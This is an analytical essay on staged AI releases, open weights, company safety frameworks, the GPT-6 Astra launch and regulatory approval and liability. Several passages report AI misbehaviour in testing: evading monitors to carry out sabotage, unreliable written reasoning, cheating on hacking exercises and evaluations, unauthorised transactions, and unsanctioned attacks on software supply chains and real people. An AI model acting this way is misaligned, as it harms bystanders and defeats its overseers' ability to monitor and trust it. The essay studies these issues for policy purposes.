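OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes further protections, including a protected workspace for each dot, rules that the user can set, and a separate check before the dot acts. OpenAI also warns users about some features that connect ChatGPT to other apps or the web. Its *Elevated Risk labels* explains that these features create risks, especially prompt injection, that the industry's protections don't yet fully address. Users can then decide whether to accept the risk, but a label alone gives them little idea of how likely an attack is or how much harm it might do.

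OpenAI opened dots to everyone on the Plus plan on 2 December, after a trial with selected Plus subscribers in November. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also announced that dots were now available in Europe and on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. About nine weeks earlier, dots had been off for large organisations unless they switched them on.

OpenAI's stated reasons for this schedule had more to do with computing power than with safety. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked Altman why only Pro subscribers had dots at first. Altman said dots needed a lot of computing power, and that a limited rollout would help both the company and its users learn how people used them. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, told Ortiz that more efficient models had made it possible to include cheaper plans.

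Learning how people use a product helps a company improve it. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes how OpenAI noticed that many requests to Operator, an earlier browsing agent, suited a different tool better, and combined the two. But a cheaper agent isn't necessarily safer. OpenAI's tests before launch found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes made unauthorised transactions. After nine weeks, the obvious questions are how often dots did this to real customers, and what rate would have led OpenAI to stop. Efficiency gains don't show either, though OpenAI may have measured the rate and been satisfied with it.

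Dots still had a more cautious start than ChatGPT agent, which reached Plus subscribers within days. A serious fault in October 2026 would have affected far fewer people than one after 2 December. A slow rollout limits harm even if the company is slow for other reasons.

### Who takes part, and who benefits

People in a trial may come to harm so that others don't. In the first example, the trial spares 1,980 people but harms 20. Volunteers who know the odds can reasonably accept that risk, particularly when the company publishes an attack rate, as Anthropic did. The risk is harder to justify when a company picks people at random without telling them. Trial users can also have weaker legal rights. For example, OpenAI's service terms offer beta features "as is". A company that expects 20 injuries instead of 2,000 could afford to compensate the injured generously, and should arguably drop its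 liability cap during the trial.

The choice of region raises a similar problem. OpenAI first released dots to individual subscribers in places where its terms cap what they can recover, and later to Europeans, who face no fixed cap. European regulation is a likely reason for the delay, and nothing shows that OpenAI chose the order to limit its liability. But the first users had the product when OpenAI knew least about it, under contracts that gave them the weakest protection.

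Bystanders don't agree to a trial, but an agent that reads its user's email also reads what friends and colleagues have written. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with the promise that "you're always in control", Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asked what would happen to the data of the user's family and employer. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* repeated the slogan a year later. A smaller trial exposes fewer bystanders, but giving the user control over the agent doesn't give bystanders control over what it does with their data.

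Restricted access can also favour people who are already powerful. Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest companies a tool that their smaller competitors lacked. People who pay $100 a month for early access to an agent get a milder version of the same advantage. There was a good reason to offer Mythos Preview first to companies whose software billions of people use, since a repair to an operating system protects everyone who installs it. That reason doesn't justify letting the same companies use the model for other profitable work, or keeping everyone else out after the urgent repairs are finished. Publishing the admission criteria and an end date would make favouritism easier to spot.

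### Models that cannot be recalled

A staged release depends almost entirely on the company being able to halt it. The company loses that ability when it publishes a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. It can delete its own copy and ask the big hosting companies to do the same, which would at least stop casual use. But it can't delete or update the copies on private machines, whose owners may never hear of a fix. If a fault harms one user in 100,000 each week and a million people keep using the old copy, it will harm about 520 people in a year.

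Safeguards are also less durable when a model's weights are released. People who have the weights can run the model without any outside filter and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, often at modest cost.

A developer that limits the first downloads to trusted people can still lose control of who has the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download. If a model stays on the developer's computers and a user shares access to it, the developer can end that access by closing the user's account.

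There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can examine the model without the company's permission, hospitals can use it without sending patients' records elsewhere, and nobody can change it silently. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who mourned the model could have kept it. These benefits may easily outweigh the loss of control for a model that can do little damage.

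Because publishing a model's weights is irreversible, a developer can first offer the model through an app or API for some months, watch what goes wrong, and release the weights only if the faults are tolerable. It should also test the model without its safeguards, since somebody will remove them. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even then it did not reach the company's "High" capability level. Altman said "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" to explain why OpenAI had postponed the release that summer for more safety tests.

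## Who decides that a product is safe enough to release?

At every step of a staged release, someone has to decide that the product is safe enough for more people to use. For the most capable models, the developer usually decides under its own safety framework, and its chief executive often has the final say. Outsiders test some models and give advice, but no American agency has to approve a chatbot before the public can use it.

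### From a test result to a decision

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. Models at either threshold need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

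Staff start with automated tests, most of which have a preset score that suggests the model has crossed a threshold. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, for instance, OpenAI set the mark at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and GPT-6 Astra scored 56%. The model passed the mark on three of the four tests for High biological ability, so OpenAI treated it as High. It passed one of the three only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90%. This is a sensible precaution, since a model may know an answer it refuses to give.

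The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a second report on the ways severe harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, and how much risk would remain. The group then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision and can do so without the group. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision.

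The vaguest step is deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no number. Suppose safeguards cut the yearly chance of a $300 billion disaster from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The expected harm falls from $3 billion a year to $30 million, but the framework provides no way to determine whether that is low enough. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said it was very unclear how much assurance the company would require. Ziosi and colleagues explain that standard risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the product.

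OpenAI's framework mostly doesn't cover everyday consumer harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To track an ability, the company must also find that the danger is new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Flattery and bad medical advice don't fit that description well, even if they hurt many people one at a time.

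OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing its sycophantic update. It said that persuasion did not meet the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI could follow the framework fully and still release a chatbot that encourages delusions, though it has other rules and tests for everyday harms, including those it promised after withdrawing the update.

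In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks the company assesses, but OpenAI still bases its decisions about the most serious risks on the older document.

### Rivals and pauses

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, gives the main role to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on internal review bodies.

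| Framework | Who can stop a launch | Can a rival's conduct loosen the requirements? | Everyday harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Yes, under stated conditions | Not covered |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, the promise to delay depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead | Not covered |
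| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal review bodies | Possibly, since the company has said its adoption of protections may depend on others | Only manipulation that could cause severe harm on a large scale |

Under its competitor clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's.

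The clause is partly reasonable, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's chatbot, OpenAI's strict refusals protect few people and still frustrate scientists with legitimate questions. But it ties OpenAI's standards to those of the least careful company. If a rival blocked 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 99% to blocking 70% and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether this increased the overall risk, while it was losing customers to the rival.

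In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also argued that it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed some of the policy's thresholds, and that no single company could meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments.

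The argument about competitors is reasonable against a long pause but weaker against a short one. If a careful company stops for two years and nobody else does, less careful companies will build the most advanced models. But in August 2026 OpenAI held back parts of its own work for several weeks, and within a month it launched the most capable model it had released widely. In the same month Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

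### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's August slowdown was the first test of its rules for Critical models. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But the framework gives detailed safeguards only for High models. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical, and on 18 August was still planning the update.

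OpenAI had already paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many other jobs until they met stricter security rules. It extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was false.

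The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient. It launched the model two days later, four weeks after the first announcement.

It is debatable whether OpenAI halted development as its framework required. The company clearly slowed down, at some cost, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It could argue that it specified the necessary safeguards as it went along. Because the framework doesn't require OpenAI to specify them in a particular place or form, an outsider would struggle to prove that the company broke the rule, even though California law requires it to follow its framework.

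Strong evidence supports the rating. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and allowed its experts to supervise only for safety. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, gave a more reserved assessment. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-style challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target.

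On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supported the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result confirms how dangerous they could be without safeguards, but it can't show whether OpenAI was right to release them with safeguards on.

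The decision to release Astra depended on its safeguards. Tested without its outer filters, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private testing companies attacked the whole system and found no bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI also limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

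The evidence on whether Astra might misbehave on its own was mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what it was doing. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

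On 28 September, 25 days after customers got access to Astra, AISI published a finding that contrasts with the results of OpenAI's exercises. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be true, because a model may respect limits in one setting and ignore them in another. But they show why a company shouldn't rely mainly on its own tests of good behaviour, especially tests it designed after a particular accident.

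I think OpenAI was right to call the model Critical, and it disclosed several facts that weakened its case for release. It is harder to say whether the safeguards were good enough. *Path to Astra* doesn't give a rate of successful attacks or misbehaviour that would have stopped the launch, so there is no agreed standard to check the decision against.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Other companies' frameworks are also vague about decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

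A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, which answers the objection that the researchers were asking for the impossible. However, the benchmark came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, and companies may reasonably dispute whether nuclear power is the right comparison.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and left it unclear who could veto a launch. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company with good practices that it documented poorly would get a low score. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written down, and the researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without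 clearly explaining why.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, came to a similar conclusion in its July 2026 AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied largely on public policies, research and news reports, plus a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

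The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, which may have affected the grades. Mistral complained that the index penalised companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls. The finding about pauses depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

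### Government testers and the White House Accord

For about two years, governments have tested some models before release. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has since signed research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Government testers don't need the companies' money, and they can draw on what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. But they depend on the companies for access, and neither institute can stop a launch.

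Government tests also have problems. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. Later that year it disclosed that AI agents in a routine test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A government that tests dangerous models can therefore harm bystanders, as a company can, and needs the same precautions.

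The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire private outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have standards to check against.

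An auditor with good access could find out whether a company follows its own framework, which outsiders could not easily establish about Astra. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one that causes trouble. Financial audits have the same weakness, but the law makes those auditors answerable to regulators and sometimes to investors. Because the Accord is voluntary, its effect will depend largely on who sees the auditors' reports and what happens after a bad one.

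### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Such an agreement could solve the problem that Anthropic cited when it weakened its pledge, since no company would have to stop alone.

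The companies would need a common measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If it gives each a probability of one in two, its perplexity is 2. Lower scores are better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it leaves room for improvement after models can answer even the hardest questions on ordinary tests.

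Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected to using perplexity as the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's objections seem right to me. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model a much better hacker without making it better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. A company at the perplexity limit could keep improving its model this way. It could also make the model slightly worse at predicting text while leaving its useful abilities intact. Secret tests in areas such as cyberattacks would be harder to game, though somebody would have to keep replacing them as models mastered them.

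Capability limits would do little about everyday harms. GPT-4o flattered people without being smarter than them, and a capability limit would not have prevented its release.

### Approval on the model of medicines

A government could instead require companies to get permission before release, as it does with drug companies. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed this in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, examined the idea for general-purpose AI in *Safe before sale* (2023). A drug company has to show regulators that its product is safe and effective for a particular use. It usually tests the drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then often thousands. After approval, it must report side effects, and the regulator can withdraw the drug.

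The main advantage of requiring a regulator's approval before release is that the company has to convince someone who doesn't profit from the launch that the product is safe. This would suit a product such as ChatGPT Health, which has a fairly clear purpose and foreseeable dangers. A regulator could require the company to report how often the chatbot plays down an emergency, and could set the acceptable rate before seeing the results.

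A general chatbot is much harder to approve because it has no single use. It also changes too quickly for a process designed for drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drug applications in 10 to 12 months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November. If each had needed a year's review, people would have been using models several generations old, with their old faults.

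A regulator could reduce the delay by approving a range of changes in advance. The FDA already does this for some medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future updates and how it will test them. For a chatbot, such a plan might allow new features without another review unless the rate of dangerous answers rose above an agreed level.

### Testing combined with liability

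Requiring a regulator's approval or requiring tests may not be enough on its own. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), models developers who create algorithms with uncertain effects on other people. In the model, neither requirement produces the best result for society. If tests are cheap, however, mandatory testing combined with liability for harm comes close, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

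A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the combination can work. Suppose a company can build a cautious product that earns $3 billion and harms nobody, or a bold one that earns $5 billion but has a 10% chance of doing $40 billion of harm. Suppose also that the company's earnings equal the product's benefit to society before any harm, and that it can pay at most $10 billion in damages. The bold product is worth $1 billion to society on average, so without testing, the cautious one is better for society.

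- If a regulator approves any product whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, the bold product passes ($5 billion against $4 billion) and the company builds it.
- If the company is liable but doesn't test, it expects to pay $1 billion in damages. The bold product still leaves it with $4 billion, so it builds that one.
- If the company must spend $100 million on a test but isn't liable, it releases the bold product whatever the test shows.
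- If it must test and is also liable, it releases the bold product only when the test finds no harm, because a harmful launch would earn $5 billion and cost $10 billion. The expected gain is $4.4 billion, both for the company and for society.

The threat of liability deters the company here, even though the company could pay for only a quarter of the harm, because it would lose more from a harmful launch than it would earn. A company that could pay only $4 billion would still launch the product.

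The result also depends on the test being good. If the test misses half of the harmful products, there is a 5% chance that the company unknowingly releases a harmful one. The bold product is then worth about $2.7 billion to society, less than the cautious one. But the company still expects to make about $4.2 billion from it, so it makes the wrong choice.

Some consumer harms fit these assumptions better than others. A company can cheaply check whether an image tool undresses people in photographs, and anyone can see who made the tool. Finding out whether a chatbot slowly makes people dependent takes months, and a court may never be sure what caused a particular person's breakdown. Testing and liability should still help with harms like these, but they won't come as close to the ideal as they do in the model.

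### What approval would cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback of regulatory approval, but it is easy to overlook because nobody knows whom an earlier release would have helped. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) concluded that the stricter American drug rules of 1962 had sharply reduced the number of new medicines and cost patients more than they saved. But American regulators had also kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, off the market. Companies may be too hasty, but regulators may be too cautious, because an official is likely to get more blame for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one.

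A regulator can come to depend on the companies it is supposed to control. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. AI regulators would also be tempted to delegate, because the companies have most of the experts, computing power and test data. A weak approval could be worse than none if it reassured users or helped a company defend itself in court.

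Approval also favours large firms. An approval cost of $10 million per product is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion and half of annual revenue for one earning $20 million. Large companies might then face fewer rivals and have less reason to improve. Exempting small companies would reduce this advantage, but they can also release dangerous models. A fairer rule would base the amount of testing on what the product can do and how many people will use it, with a levy on the largest developers covering part of the cost.

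These costs are easiest to justify for models that could help cause a catastrophe and for products sold for risky purposes such as medical advice. Requiring approval for every change to a chatbot's tone would cost far more and might delay fixing a fault. For those changes, a regulator could set the required tests, let the company release updates that pass, and keep the power to order a rollback.
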